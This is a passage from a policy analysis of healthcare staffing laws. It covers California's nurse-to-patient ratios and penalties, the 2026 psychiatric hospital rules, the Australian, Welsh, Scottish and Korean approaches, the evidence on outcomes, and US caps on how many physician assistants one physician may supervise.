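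The law had no clear effect on hospitals' finances. Operating margins fell between 1999 and 2007, but Medicare and the state changed their payments in the same period, and making buildings safe in earthquakes cost far more than the ratios did. Chief executives said the ratios were hard to pay for, and some cut other services. Nursing managers found it easier to defend their budgets because they could point to a legal requirement. Nurses' wages rose faster in California than in other states after the ratios, according to a 2009 study by Mark, Harless and Spetz that Aiken and colleagues cite, though a general shortage of nurses may have been the reason.

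### Why the outcome studies disagree

Supporters of ratios often cite the 2010 study by Aiken and colleagues as proof that California's law saved lives. The researchers linked nurses' reports to the records of 1.1 million surgical patients in 444 hospitals. Each additional patient per nurse was associated with 13% higher odds of death in California, 10% in New Jersey and 6% in Pennsylvania. They calculated that 222 of 1,598 surgical deaths in New Jersey (13.9%) and 264 of 2,479 in Pennsylvania (10.6%) would have been avoided if nurses there had had California's average workload.

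These are predictions from a statistical model for two states that had no ratio law. The study did not measure whether deaths fell in California after 2004, because all its data on nurses come from a single year. Before adjustment for how ill the patients were, just under 1% of surgical patients died in each of the three states, despite California's lighter workloads. The evidence comes from comparisons between hospitals in the same state, which raise the same doubts about cause as this group's earlier studies. The researchers say they can't establish causality.

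Studies that followed California's hospitals over time found little change in patients' outcomes. The UCSF researchers tracked pressure sores, blood clots, infections after surgery, deaths from pneumonia and failure to rescue, and found that no trend changed when the ratios were introduced. Failure to rescue and pneumonia deaths improved, but they had already been improving for years. Aiken and colleagues report that two other studies, by Donaldson and colleagues in 2005 and Bolton and colleagues in 2007, found no effect on falls or pressure sores, but argue that these are poor tests because research in general has not consistently linked them to staffing.

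Part of the disagreement arises because the expected effect is small. If the law raised nursing hours per patient by 16%, a nurse who used to have five patients would now have about 4.3. If each patient fewer lowers the odds of death as much as in the 2002 Pennsylvania study, the odds would fall by a little under 5%. A ward where 20 of every 1,000 patients died would then have 19 deaths instead. That difference would matter a great deal across a whole state, but it is easy to miss when death rates are already falling for other reasons.

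Statewide averages make the effect even harder to see. About half of California's nurses said their ratios had not changed since the law, and more than half of hospitals already complied when it passed. Aiken and colleagues summarize work by Sochalski and colleagues on the years 1993 to 2001, which found that extra nursing hours reduced deaths from heart attacks most where staffing had been worst. If that held after 2004, most of the benefit would be in a minority of hospitals, and a statewide average would dilute it. Hiring before the ratios took effect may also have moved some of the benefit into the "before" period.

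The comparison of three states therefore doesn't prove that the ratios reduced deaths, though the before-and-after studies don't rule out a modest reduction. The evidence that nurses' workloads fell is stronger. Among staff nurses, 74% believed that care had improved, as did 62% of senior nursing managers, who had less to gain from lighter workloads. But most of the hospital leaders in the UCSF interviews had noticed no significant change in quality.

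### From no fines to daily fines

Many hospitals did not appear to meet the ratios in 2004, and for the first 16 years the state had no fine specifically for breaking them. Even so, most nurses had legal workloads by 2006 (see the table above), although 12% of those on medical and surgical wards had more than five patients. The survey covered only the number of patients each nurse had on the last shift, so it would have missed many short lapses during meals.

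Senate Bill 227 (SB 227) introduced fines for violating the ratios in January 2020, under terms set out in the California Department of Public Health's *Notice of New Penalties for Violating Nurse to Patient Staffing Ratios* (2020). A hospital pays $15,000 for a first violation and $30,000 for each later one, and its record is cleared after three years without a violation. The department must check the ratios during unannounced inspections. A hospital can avoid a fine if it shows that the shortage was unpredictable and uncontrollable, that it acted promptly to fill the gap, and that it exhausted its on-call list of nurses and the charge nurse.

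The weakness in enforcement was a rule that counted all the staffing violations found in one inspection as a single violation. If a nurse costs $100 an hour, a hospital that left one 12-hour nursing shift unfilled every day for 30 days would save $36,000. An inspector who found all 30 violations could fine a first offender only $15,000, so the hospital would still save $21,000.

The California Department of Public Health's *Nurse-to-Patient Ratios Penalties and Clarification on Unpredictable Situations Affecting Staffing Levels* (September 2023) clarified when hospitals can be excused for unpredictable shortages. An emergency does not automatically excuse a hospital. Hospitals should expect staff to call in sick during the flu season, and they must plan for weekends, holidays, leave and surges in patients. A hospital that is regularly short of nurses can't call the shortage unpredictable.

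Senate Bill 596 (SB 596) closed the gap in the fines by making each day out of ratio a separate violation. It took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the California Department of Public Health's *Senate Bill (SB) 596* (2026). (Watkins and Stone give January 31, but the department enforces the law.) A night shift that is short of nurses before and after midnight counts as two violations. The hospital in the example would now owe $15,000 for the first day and $30,000 for each of the other 29, or $885,000. With fines that large, the hospital would lose money on average by breaking the rule if the chance of detection were above about 4%, provided the inspector could document every day.

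The new law also narrows the on-call excuse. The on-call list includes only nurses who are scheduled to be on call for that shift and unit or who belong to a regular float pool. A manager who calls nurses on their day off and gets no answer has not exhausted the list. Hospitals must therefore pay for standby staff in advance if they want to use the excuse, and must keep records of which nurses were on standby. Watkins and Stone add that fines can reach $125,000 for repeated violations that put patients in immediate jeopardy.

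### Psychiatric hospitals since June 2026

AB 394 covered psychiatric hospitals from the start, but for more than twenty years the state set no ratios for the freestanding ones that it does not run. These hospitals decided their own staffing by assessing patients' needs. A San Francisco Chronicle investigation by Dizikes and Palomino led the state to set ratios. It found that hundreds of patients at for-profit psychiatric hospitals had reported physical or sexual abuse, and that some had seriously injured themselves or died when no one was watching. Working Nurse reports that the health department has cited such hospitals for at least 17 patient deaths. The Chronicle also found far fewer serious safety violations in the psychiatric units of general hospitals, which already had ratios, although those units differ from for-profit hospitals in other ways.

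In 2025 the legislature ordered emergency rules by the end of January 2026. The hospital association warned that at least 800 beds would close if the rules started then, and it wanted about a year to hire. CalMatters (2026) reported that law enforcement organizations and behavioral health groups were also concerned about closures. The department moved the start to June 1.

The delay also gave nurses time to change the text. The draft in the California Department of Public Health's *Emergency Regulations for Acute Psychiatric Hospitals* (2025) let one registered nurse assess up to 24 patients in a 12-hour shift when vocational nurses or psychiatric technicians were caring for them. The department wrote this as a limit, but removed it after the nurses' union read it as permission to spread one registered nurse over 24 patients. In *California Nurses Association registered nurses celebrate their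 victory*, National Nurses United claims credit for other changes as well. Hospitals may not average their staffing over a shift or any longer period, so four patients per nurse by day can't make up for eight at night. There is no separate night ratio, and administrators with duties other than direct care don't count toward the ratio.

The hospital association said hospitals had hired more than 1,100 nurses by mid-May and put the statewide cost of the rule at over $145 million. *Making a bad situation worse*, in Becker's Behavioral Health, reported that 24 of the 35 affected hospitals had asked for temporary waivers and about 12 had received them by early June. Most lasted only a few months. Some let mental health workers cover for nurses during breaks, since break coverage was the part of the rule that general hospitals had also found hardest.

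Sixty-five psychiatric beds closed in the first weeks of the new ratios, about half of them for children and adolescents. The California Hospital Association's *New Staffing Ratios Force Bed Closures* (2026) says that four counties lost an average of 15% of their psychiatric beds and that Contra Costa County lost 29%. More than two months after the ratios took effect, the total was still just under 70, and the association knew of no unit that had reopened, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *California's psych nurse ratio fallout prompts a new state inspection unit*. The closures removed roughly 1% of California's 7,000 or so psychiatric beds. The association had warned of losing 800 beds, but it had assumed the ratios would start in January, before most of the hiring. Closures can still have severe local effects, because only 15 of the state's 58 counties have psychiatric beds for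 young people. John Muir Health, a hospital system near San Francisco, closed a ten-bed unit for children under twelve.

A fixed ratio can turn a small shortage of staff into a larger loss of beds. A manager at John Muir said the hospital needed three extra nurses just to cover breaks, and that at six patients per nurse this meant 18 fewer patients. The calculation holds only while the hospital can't hire three more nurses. It also depends on the "at all times" rule, which requires enough nurses on a unit even while its patients are in group therapy with other staff.

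Some facilities avoid a staffing rule by keeping their size below its cutoff. California requires nursing homes with at least 100 beds to have a registered nurse on duty around the clock. Nordqvist (2026), in *California nursing homes cluster just below a staffing-rule cutoff*, describes a study of historical records in which homes were 158 times as likely to report 99 beds as 100. According to the study's estimates, the cutoff restricted capacity and added few nurses at the homes that stayed above it. The psychiatric ratios apply to hospitals of every size, so an owner can't avoid them by limiting beds but can still close a unit.

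The cuts to mental health counselors and unlicensed workers, who don't count toward the ratio, resemble those that nurses in general hospitals reported after 2004, but they seem to be deeper. In Becker's Behavioral Health's *Rebids, resignations and reshuffling*, a nurse at John Muir said her unit had gone from three counselors to one. Nurses now do laundry, escort patients to activities and help them wash. Hospital managers blame the cost of the additional nurses, and one said that a ten-bed unit with 12 or 13 staff made no sense. The union's Carmen Comsti replied that the rule doesn't require hospitals to cut anyone. The text doesn't, but it sets a minimum for only one group of staff, which makes the others the easiest place to save money.

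The main dispute over the ratio itself is now about the night shift. The hospital association wants one nurse for every twelve patients at night, on the grounds that sleeping patients need less treatment. Comsti calls the idea that patients are different at night a fallacy, because those at risk of suicide still need constant watching. John Muir hired about 30 nurses, largely for nights, and then obtained a waiver that allowed fewer. The nurse there said the hospital was canceling four to seven nurses' shifts every night.

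So far the reports cover closed beds, new nurses and lost jobs, mostly using the hospital association's figures, and they don't show whether assaults and deaths have fallen. The department has set up an inspection unit for psychiatric hospitals with clinically trained reviewers. In July it asked for comments on a night ratio and the role of mental health workers (California Department of Public Health, *Notice of Stakeholder Meeting for Acute Psychiatric Hospitals Regulations*, 2026). Twenty legislators from both parties have urged it to revise the rules so that closed beds can reopen. The emergency rules last 180 days unless the department renews them. For the permanent version, the hospital association wants to count supervised technicians and counselors toward the ratio and drop the phrase "at all times", while the union wants to count only registered nurses and lower the limit for children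 to four.

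## Other designs for nurse staffing laws: ward averages and calculated staffing levels

California limits how many patients each nurse can have at all times. The Australian states of Victoria and Queensland instead set the number of nurses for a whole ward and let the nurse in charge divide up the patients. Wales and Scotland require health boards, the public bodies that run hospitals there, to work out how many nurses each ward needs, and set no number themselves.

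| | Victoria (2015) | Queensland (2016) | Wales (2016) | Scotland (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the law fixes | Nurses per ward, by hospital level and shift | Average patients per nurse on listed wards, by day and night | A duty to calculate a level for each ward and maintain it | A method for deciding on staffing |
| Who decides | Parliament | The government, by regulation | A person the health board designates | The health board, after clinical advice |
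| Exceptions | Uneven loads within a ward; phase-in periods | Ministerial exemptions of up to six months | The board must take only "all reasonable steps" | Managers may accept a risk that staff report |
| Reporting | Breaches, in the annual report | Staffing data, which the health department may publish | Shortfalls and resulting harm, every three years | Compliance, every year |
| After a breach | Local dispute process, then a court | No specific fine | No specific fine | No specific fine; a national body monitors boards |

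### Victoria: ward totals, rounding and hospital levels

Victoria's ratios began in 2000 as part of a labor agreement for public hospitals. The state made them law in 2015 so that later governments could not bargain them away. On a general ward, the ratio depends on the shift and on which of four levels the hospital is in (Victorian Department of Health, *Hospital classification review algorithms*, 2026). Level 1 hospitals, the largest, must have one nurse for every four patients by day and one for every eight at night, plus a nurse in charge.

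The ratio determines how many nurses the ward needs in total, and individual nurses may have more patients than it suggests. The Victorian Department of Health and Human Services' *Guide to implementation of amendments to the Safe Patient Care* (2020) gives the example of a ward with 28 patients and seven nurses. Three nurses care for the nine sickest patients, one nurse has four patients, and the other three have five each. If the law limited every nurse to four patients, this ward would need an eighth nurse to give the sickest patients the same attention. But under a ward-wide ratio, a nurse with five patients can't show a breach just by counting them.

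Rounding can change how many nurses a ward must have. Until 2019, a hospital could round down if the leftover patients required half a nurse or less and care would stay safe. Amendments phased in between 2019 and 2023 require hospitals to always round up. The table below applies these rules to a ward with 26 patients, using the ratios listed in *Improved ratios for 26 public hospitals FAQs*, a guide from the state's nursing union, ANMF (Vic Branch). The table leaves out the nurse in charge.

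| Rule | Morning | Afternoon | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victoria, level 1 | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| Victoria, level 1, with the old rounding | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Victoria, level 2 | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| Victoria, level 3 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Victoria, level 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Queensland | 7 | 7 | 4 |

At a level 1 hospital, the new rounding rule raises the daily total from 15 nursing shifts to 18 without changing the ratio. California's limit of five patients per nurse would require six nurses at all hours, plus cover for breaks, so the ward would have fewer nurses during the day than in Victoria and more at night.

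A hospital's level can make an even larger difference. Victoria's levels had hardly changed in 25 years, although some regional hospitals had grown much busier. The state now plans to reclassify 26 hospitals, which the union says will require 253 more full-time nurses and A$109.7 million. One hospital would move from level 4 to level 2, so a ward there with 26 patients would have seven nurses in the morning instead of five. According to the Victorian Department of Health's *Nursing and midwifery*, the bill passed the lower house in July 2026, and the first changes would start in July 2027.

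Some wards combine patients who fall under different ratios. Every six months, hospitals must publish a blended ratio for each of these wards, based on how many patients of each kind they expect. In Northern Health's *Published Safe Patient Care Act August 2026* (2026), one ward has 22 cardiology beds at one nurse to four patients and six coronary care beds at one to two. The cardiology beds need 5.5 nurses and the coronary care beds need 3, for a total of 8.5 nurses for 28 beds. This gives a blended ratio of one to 3.29, and the ward needs nine nurses after rounding. If a hospital doesn't nominate such a ward and publish its ratio, the strictest ratio applies to the whole ward. This ward would then need 14 nurses instead of nine, which gives the hospital a strong reason to publish on time.

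The penalties for breaking the ratios are much weaker. Disputes start inside the hospital, and a magistrates' court can then impose up to 60 penalty units, or roughly A$12,000, for a serious and willful breach. The government argued in the speech introducing the Victorian Department of Health's *Safe Patient Care (Nurse to Patient and Midwife to Patient Ratios) Bill* (2015) that this penalty and the duty to report breaches would be enough to deter hospitals. Deterrence probably depends on the union noticing breaches and pursuing them.

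Victoria has also introduced stricter ratios gradually. Its 2025 amendments require one nurse per occupied bed in larger intensive care units, although a nurse may care for two patients who are not critically ill. Under the Victorian Department of Health's *Guide to implementation of the Safe Patient Care* (2025), hospitals had to provide 25% of the additional staff at first, 75% from December 2025 and all from July 2026. Staff could not start disputes over the new ratios during the first two stages, and the department did not expect hospitals to fill the gaps with agency nurses or overtime. This gave hospitals time to recruit permanent staff, who saved more lives per shift than agency nurses in the English data.

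### Queensland: a ratio that ministers can suspend

Queensland's law applies only to wards that the government lists by regulation. These wards must average no more than four patients per nurse in the morning and afternoon and seven at night. In a ward with 26 patients, six nurses would average 4.3 patients each, so the ward needs seven nurses during the day. It needs four at night, the same as in a level 1 hospital in Victoria, even though Queensland's night ratio is stricter. With 29 patients, Victoria requires four nurses at night and Queensland requires five.

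Queensland had to decide which nurses count toward the ratio. Under the explanatory notes to the Queensland Government's 2015 bill, any nurse at or near the ward who could step in would have counted, including shift coordinators. A hospital could therefore have met the ratio with coordinators who had no patients of their own. The Queensland Government's 2016 amendments narrowed the count to nurses directly caring for at least one of the patients.

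Before adding a hospital service to the list, the minister must consider whether it can comply and what compliance would cost. The minister can exempt a service for three months, for example if it can't recruit enough staff, and extend the exemption once by up to three more. The health department must publish each exemption. Queensland also kept its older planning method, which calculates nursing hours from patients' needs, the layout of the ward and other factors, with the ratio as a minimum.

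### Wales and Scotland: calculation without a set number

The *Nurse Staffing Levels (Wales) Act 2016* followed failings in nursing care in the UK, including those that led to a public inquiry into the Mid Staffordshire hospital trust in England. Since 2018, each Welsh health board has had to designate a person to calculate the nurse staffing level for every adult medical and surgical ward. The requirement has also covered children's wards since 2021. The designated person combines professional judgment, a planning tool's estimate based on patients' acuity, and evidence of how much patients' wellbeing depends on nursing, such as records of falls, pressure sores and medication errors. The board must take all reasonable steps to maintain that level and must tell patients what it is.

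For the ward with 26 patients, suppose the planning tool indicates six nurses by day and four at night. The ward manager points out that half of the patients are in single rooms, where nurses can't easily see them, and that most recorded falls happen at night. The designated person might settle on seven nurses by day and five at night. Another ward with 26 patients, most of them almost ready to go home, might need five and three, and both staffing levels would be lawful.

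This flexibility makes compliance figures hard to interpret. A ward that calculates a need for six nurses and provides six complies fully, while a ward with similar patients that calculates a need for eight and provides seven has a shortfall, even though it is better staffed. A board could also fit the calculation to its budget, as with California's patient classification systems. Wales reduces that risk by using the same acuity scale nationwide and making a designated person responsible for the result, but the board still employs that person and pays for the nurses.

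Scotland's Health and Care (Staffing) Act 2019, in force since April 2024, covers all clinical staff. For many types of ward, it also requires a "common staffing method". A health board would run two planning tools on the ward with 26 patients, one based on workload and the other on professional judgment. It would then consider quality measures, vacancies, staff skills, and comments from patients and staff before deciding whether to change the staffing. The law does not require the board to adopt the staffing level the tools produce.

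The Scottish law also requires boards to assess staffing risks in real time, and any member of staff can report one. If the person in charge can't fix the problem, the report goes to more senior managers, who must explain their decision to the staff who raised it. Boards must also report to the government when they pay an agency more than 150% of what their own employee would cost. A board that skips these steps can break the law even if the ward had enough nurses, but following them doesn't guarantee enough nurses.

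Both laws apply to every health board in the country, so researchers have no exempt boards to compare with the rest. Queensland, by contrast, applied its ratios to only some of its hospitals.

### The evaluation of Queensland's ratios

Queensland commissioned a study before its ratios took effect. *Effects of nurse-to-patient ratio legislation on nurse staffing and patient mortality* (McHugh, Aiken and colleagues, 2021) compared 27 hospitals that had to meet the ratios with 28 that treated similar patients but did not have to meet them. It used records of 231,902 medical and surgical patients from 2016 and 257,253 from 2018, and measured staffing through surveys of 17,010 nurses.

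| Outcome | Change in ratio hospitals | Change in comparison hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Death within 30 days (odds ratio) | 0.89 (0.84 to 0.95) | 1.07 (0.97 to 1.17) |
| Readmission within 7 days (odds ratio) | 1.00 (0.95 to 1.04) | 1.06 (1.01 to 1.12) |

The odds of death fell by 11% in the ratio hospitals, while the 7% rise in the other hospitals could be due to chance. Stays shortened in both groups, but by about 5% more in the ratio hospitals. Each reduction of one patient per nurse was associated with 7% lower odds of death (confidence interval 1% to 14%), 7% lower odds of readmission and 3% shorter stays.

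The policy brief *Safe Staffing* (Aiken, 2025) converts these results into 145 fewer deaths, 255 fewer readmissions and 29,222 fewer days in hospital over two years. It puts the avoided costs at about A$70 million, more than twice the cost of the additional nurses. Much of that saving may be freed beds rather than money, because a hospital that discharges one patient early usually admits another.

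The fall in deaths seems too large for the change in staffing to explain. Dividing 0.89 by 1.07 gives 0.83, so the odds of death fell by about 17% relative to the comparison hospitals. But Aiken reports that nurses in the ratio hospitals had on average nearly one fewer patient than before, which would account for only about 7%. Random errors in nurses' reports of their workload may have made the link between staffing and deaths look weaker than it is. Other improvements at the ratio hospitals, or a chance rise in deaths at the comparison hospitals, could also explain the gap.

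The design can't separate these explanations. With only one measurement before the law and one after, nobody can check whether deaths were already falling faster in the ratio hospitals. Only 36 of the 55 hospitals had reliable staffing figures. The government also didn't choose the hospitals at random. The minister had to consider whether a service could comply, so the ratios may have gone to hospitals that were already better able to improve.

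Even so, this is stronger evidence for a ratio law than the comparison of California with two other states, because it follows the same hospitals before and after the change. The estimate per patient is also plausible. In *Case for hospital nurse-to-patient ratio legislation in Queensland, Australia, hospitals*, McHugh, Aiken and colleagues (2020) compared 68 of the state's public hospitals with one another before the law and found 12% higher odds of death for each additional patient per nurse. If comparisons between hospitals exaggerate the effect, the estimate from changes over time should be lower, as it is here, although the two confidence intervals overlap.

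### Why a similar law changed nothing in Massachusetts

Massachusetts passed a law in 2014 that limits intensive care nurses to one or two patients each. The hospital chooses a tool to score patients' acuity, and the score and the unit's nurses determine which limit applies. *Patient Outcomes After the Introduction of Statewide ICU Nurse Staffing Regulations* (Law, Stevens and colleagues, 2018) compared six teaching hospitals in the state with 114 elsewhere, using about 600,000 intensive care admissions a year. The study left out the year before the deadline, when hospitals might have been hiring early.

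The study found no benefit. Deaths fell slightly in both groups relative to the number expected for such patients, and the difference-in-differences estimate was an odds ratio of 1.01 (confidence interval 0.96 to 1.06). Complications stayed at about 0.7% of patients in both groups. Results were similar for community hospitals and for patients on ventilators. Opponents of ratios use the study as evidence that such laws don't work. For example, a nursing director at Park Nicollet Methodist Hospital (2023) attached it to a letter urging Minnesota's legislators to reject a ratio bill.

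The most likely reason for the different results is that Massachusetts barely changed its staffing. Its intensive care nurses already averaged 1.38 patients each, well below the limit of two, and this fell to 1.28 after the law. In other states, which had no such law, the average fell from 1.35 to 1.31. The law's estimated effect was therefore about 0.05 patients per nurse, which could be due to chance. Queensland's wards started at an average of 5.5 patients per nurse, and those covered by the ratios cut this by nearly one patient.

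If nursing time matters as much in intensive care as it did on Queensland's wards, the Massachusetts law would have lowered the odds of death by only about 1%. The study could not have detected such a small effect, so its results are compatible with Queensland's. Law and colleagues suggest other possible reasons, including the freedom that hospitals had in choosing and using an acuity tool. They had staffing data from only three Massachusetts hospitals, so these explanations are hard to tell apart. Their study is good evidence that this law did not help, but poor evidence about laws that make hospitals hire more nurses.

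### Korea's change from beds to patients

Since 1999, South Korea's national health insurer has paid hospitals more for nursing if they have more nurses per bed. It sorts hospitals into seven grades, from fewer than 2.5 beds per nurse (grade 1) to six or more (grade 7). The formula counts all the ward nurses a hospital employs, not just those on duty. Since a nurse works about five of the 21 shifts in a week, 2.5 beds per employed nurse means at least ten beds per nurse on a shift. Grade 1 therefore allows far heavier workloads than Victoria's or California's limits, although its number looks stricter.

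Counting beds put hospitals with many empty beds at a disadvantage. Kim, Lee and Jung (2024), in *Improvement in nurse staffing ratios according to policy changes*, explain that such hospitals could hire nurses and improve care without reaching a better grade, so they paid for the nurses but got no extra payment. In 2018 the government began counting patients instead for hospitals in rural areas and smaller cities. In 2020 it extended the change to most other hospitals, but not to hospitals in Seoul or the largest specialist hospitals.

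A hospital with 100 beds, 60 patients and 20 nurses has five beds per nurse, which is grade 6, but three patients per nurse, which is grade 3. The new formula, which counts patients instead of beds, raises the hospital's grade and income even if it hires no more nurses.

Kim and colleagues followed 1,339 hospitals from 2017 to 2021. About 60% of those that switched from counting beds to counting patients in 2018 and 66% of those that switched in 2020 improved their grade, compared with 23% of those that still counted beds. The researchers credit the financial incentive, but they measured staffing by the grade itself, and the formula for the grade changed during the study. Some hospitals probably hired nurses, but these figures can't separate the effect of hiring from the effect of the new formula. Hospitals that lost patients during the pandemic would also have moved up under that formula.

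Patients did not clearly benefit. Yoon and Kwon (2026), in *Effect of Nurses' Working Conditions Improvement Policy on Patient Outcomes*, compared 60 hospitals that gained a better grade and more income in 2018 with 39 whose grade stayed the same. The government recommended that hospitals spend at least 70% of the new income on nurses' working conditions, which could mean higher pay or childcare as well as more nurses. A year later, in-hospital deaths had not changed relative to the comparison group. Stays were 5% shorter, much as in Queensland, but the odds of readmission within seven days were 19% higher, which may mean hospitals sent some patients home too early.

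## Limits on how many physician assistants and nurse practitioners one physician may supervise

Many US states limit how many physician assistants (PAs) one physician may supervise. Some of these caps also cover nurse practitioners (NPs), nurses with graduate training who diagnose patients and prescribe medicines. PAs and NPs usually see patients without the physician in the room, so a cap can protect patients only through its effect on the physician's supervision.

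### What the physician has to do

The Kansas State Board of Healing Arts' *Kansas Statutes Annotated and Kansas Administrative Regulations* (2023) requires the physician and the PA to sign an agreement listing the services and drugs the PA may provide. The physician or a named substitute must be reachable, at least by telephone, whenever the PA might be seeing patients. For the first 30 days, the physician must review and sign the record of every patient the PA sees within seven days of the visit. After that, the rules require only an evaluation at least once a year. Before working at a separate location, a PA must spend 80 hours under a physician's direct supervision.

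Texas lets the physician and the PA or NP decide how many charts to review but requires them to hold documented meetings at least once a month, according to Justia's *Prescriptive Authority Agreement* (2024). South Carolina used to require special approval from its medical board when the physician was more than 45 miles away. According to Justia's *Supervising physicians; scope of practice guidelines* (2023), the state has required this approval since 2018 whenever the two work at different sites, unless another provision allows the arrangement.

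A duty to review every chart would limit how many PAs a physician could supervise even without a cap. If each PA sees 20 patients a day and the physician spends three minutes on each record, reviewing one PA's records takes an hour a day, and reviewing ten PAs' records takes ten hours. Florida allows ten PAs per physician, but nobody may require the physician to review and cosign their charts (Florida Senate, *2024 Florida Statutes*, 2024). According to the Pennsylvania Medical Society (2023), Pennsylvania's medical board proposed to raise the number of PAs per physician and to require countersigning of every chart only during a PA's first 12 months after graduation or in a new specialty.

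### The limits in five states

| State and period | Limit per physician | Who counts | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, 2008 to 2025 | 4 at any one time | PAs | 8 for in-home health evaluations, from 2024 |
| California, since January 2026 | 8 at any one time | PAs | Declared emergencies |
| Kansas, until January 2016 | 2 full-time equivalents | PAs | No limit in medical care facilities |
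| Kansas, since January 2016 | No overall limit; 3 at separate locations, or 5 with the board's approval | PAs | None above 5 |
| Florida, since 2021 | 10 at any one time | PAs | None in the sentence that sets the limit |
| Texas, since 2013 | 7 people or 7 full-time equivalents | PAs and NPs who prescribe under an agreement | Hospitals; practices for underserved patients |
| South Carolina, since 2019 | 6 full-time equivalents under agreement, and 6 people working at any one time | PAs and NPs | The board can approve more |

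California's current limit comes from Assembly Bill 1501, which amended section 3516 (Counsel Stack, *California § 3516*, 2026). Kansas's older limit expired under a clause in the state's statute (Kansas Office of Revisor of Statutes, *Practice of physician assistant; direction and supervision of physician*). Physicians there now decide how many physician assistants (PAs) to supervise on site, based on factors such as patient complexity and each PA's experience. To supervise four or five PAs at separate locations, a physician must also show that the PAs work no more than 200 hours a week combined.

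Secondary sources often misstate Kansas's limit. A table in Kidd's *Revisiting California's Supervising Physician-to-Physician Assistant Ratio Requirement* (2024) lists Kansas as having raised its cap from three to five, but both numbers apply only to PAs at separate locations. A database copy of the rule, Kansas Administrative Regulations' *Limitation on number of physician assistants supervised* (2025), still has the 2005 text, which required approval to supervise more than two PAs.

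Kidd also lists 20 states with no cap in 2024. Three years earlier, KFF's *Physician Assistant Scope of Practice Laws* (2021) had counted 15.

### One physician and ten part-time PAs

Suppose a physician has agreements with ten PAs who each work 20 hours a week at the physician's own clinic, which isn't in a hospital or an underserved area. Together they work as many hours as five full-time PAs. The clinic can schedule five at a time or have all ten work the same days.

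| Rule | Five working at a time | All ten working at once |
|---|---|---|
| California until 2025: 4 at any one time | Unlawful | Unlawful |
| California since 2026: 8 at any one time | Lawful | Unlawful |
| Florida: 10 at any one time | Lawful | Lawful |
| Texas: 7 people or 7 full-time equivalents | Lawful | Lawful |
| South Carolina: 6 full-time equivalents and 6 at any one time | Lawful | Unlawful |
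| Alabama: 360 hours of PA work a week | Lawful | Lawful |
| A hypothetical cap of 7 signed agreements | Unlawful | Unlawful |

The California rows assume that "at any one time" refers to the PAs working at that moment, but the statute doesn't define the phrase. If it covers every PA who currently has an agreement with the physician, ten PAs would exceed the limit however their shifts were scheduled. Wisconsin avoided this uncertainty in 2014 by limiting physicians to four "on duty" PAs at once. Hall Render's *Wisconsin MEB Changes Physician Assistant Supervision Requirements* (2014) pointed out that this let a physician supervise an unlimited number over time. For example, a physician could supervise four PAs during the day, four others in the evening and another four overnight.

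Each counting unit measures a different part of the supervisor's work. The number of PAs on duty determines how many might need advice at once. The number of charts grows with the hours worked, so full-time equivalents are a better guide to it. Meetings and evaluations, however, depend on the number of people. If a Texas physician meets each PA separately, ten half-time PAs require at least 120 meetings a year and five full-time PAs require 60, although both groups count equally toward the cap. South Carolina limits both hours and people on duty, but its full-time-equivalent wording still allows any number of part-time agreements.

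Exemptions can matter more than the number. According to the Texas Medical Board's *Supervision and Prescriptive Delegation*, a physician may supervise any number of PAs and NPs, because the limit of seven applies only to those who prescribe. Texas Medical Association's *Delegating Prescriptive Authority* calls seven "a firm number" with no waivers, but even that limit doesn't apply in hospitals or in practices that serve underserved patients. Texas instead limits the number of places where hospital-based physicians may delegate prescribing. Under Public.Law's *Tex. Occ. Code Section 157.054*, they need the board's approval to delegate in this way at more than one hospital or two long-term care facilities. The exemption for practices that serve underserved patients makes sense as a way of getting care to more people, but it is hard to justify on safety grounds, since a PA there may have few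 colleagues to ask for help.

The effect of a cap also depends on whether it counts PAs and NPs together. In Texas and South Carolina it does, so each NP a physician supervises leaves room for one fewer PA. Florida's limit of ten covers only PAs, and the state has no stated limit on NPs, according to Schreyer, Kuhn and Norton (2025) in *Emergency Physician Assessment of Productivity and Supervision Practices*. A Florida physician with ten PAs could therefore add NPs without exceeding the cap.

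### Where the numbers came from

None of the provisions in the first table gives a reason for its limit. The Kansas legislature told the medical board to consider PAs' training, the places where they work and the needs of each region, but did not say how to turn those factors into a number. The Florida Senate's *Committee Amendment* (2021) simply replaces "four" with "10". California's new limit of eight may have come from the exception for in-home health evaluations, which Hooper Lundy's *New California Law Increases Maximum Physician-to-PA Supervision Ratio* dates to 2024.

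Kidd found no public data to support California's old limit of four PAs, and counted 13 states that had raised their caps within seven years, to between four and ten. The number of PAs a physician can safely supervise probably doesn't vary this much between states, and it probably didn't more than double in Florida in one year. The caps look like political compromises, as the nurse ratios partly were, but the legislators who set the caps had much less research to draw on.

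### What the research covers

No study seems to have directly compared one cap with another. Kidd knew of no peer-reviewed study of whether raising or removing a cap improves access to care, and found no clear evidence that California's cap improved safety or lowered costs. Researchers could use the 13 states that raised their caps for a difference-in-differences study. They would need to know how many PAs each physician actually supervised, because a higher cap can't affect patients if physicians were already well below the old one.

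The available studies deal with looser practice laws in general. Kidd cites a 2023 study in which DePalma and colleagues examined malpractice payments and found no increase in risk from removing restrictions on PAs. That is mildly reassuring, but many injured patients never receive a payment, and practice laws cover much more than caps.

The Utah Office of Professional Licensure Review's *2025 Periodic Review* (2026) found that the rate of substantiated complaints against PAs between 2017 and 2022 was similar to the rates for NPs and physicians. Investigators reread 18 complaints and found evidence of patient harm in two. Utah lets experienced PAs work without a physician, but only about 5% do so, and the office warns that complaints probably understate harm. The figures are therefore better evidence that PAs are generally safe than that supervision can be removed.

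California suspended its cap of four PAs per physician from March 2020 to February 2023 because of the pandemic. Kidd reports that the state's PA board received no complaints then about physicians exceeding four. This is weak evidence, because patients rarely know how many PAs their physician supervises, and Kidd doesn't report how many physicians went above four. Kidd is a PA who later testified, as the board's president, in the hearings on the bill that doubled the limit.

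In late 2023, Schreyer and colleagues asked about 4,000 members of the American Academy of Emergency Medicine how many clinicians they could supervise safely, and 196 replied. For direct supervision, the most common answer was one per physician for PAs and NPs, and two or three for resident physicians, who are doctors in training. Sixty of the 196 thought no ratio was safe under indirect supervision.

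The survey used a stricter definition of supervision than most state laws, so these answers don't necessarily show that Florida's limit of ten is far too high. Direct supervision meant that the physician personally evaluated every patient. If ten PAs each saw one patient an hour, the physician would evaluate ten patients an hour, almost four times the average of 2.6 respondents reported. Even indirect supervision meant discussing every patient during the visit, whereas Kansas and Florida require only that the physician be available. The survey is better evidence that emergency physicians distrust supervision at a distance than that the cap should be one or two.

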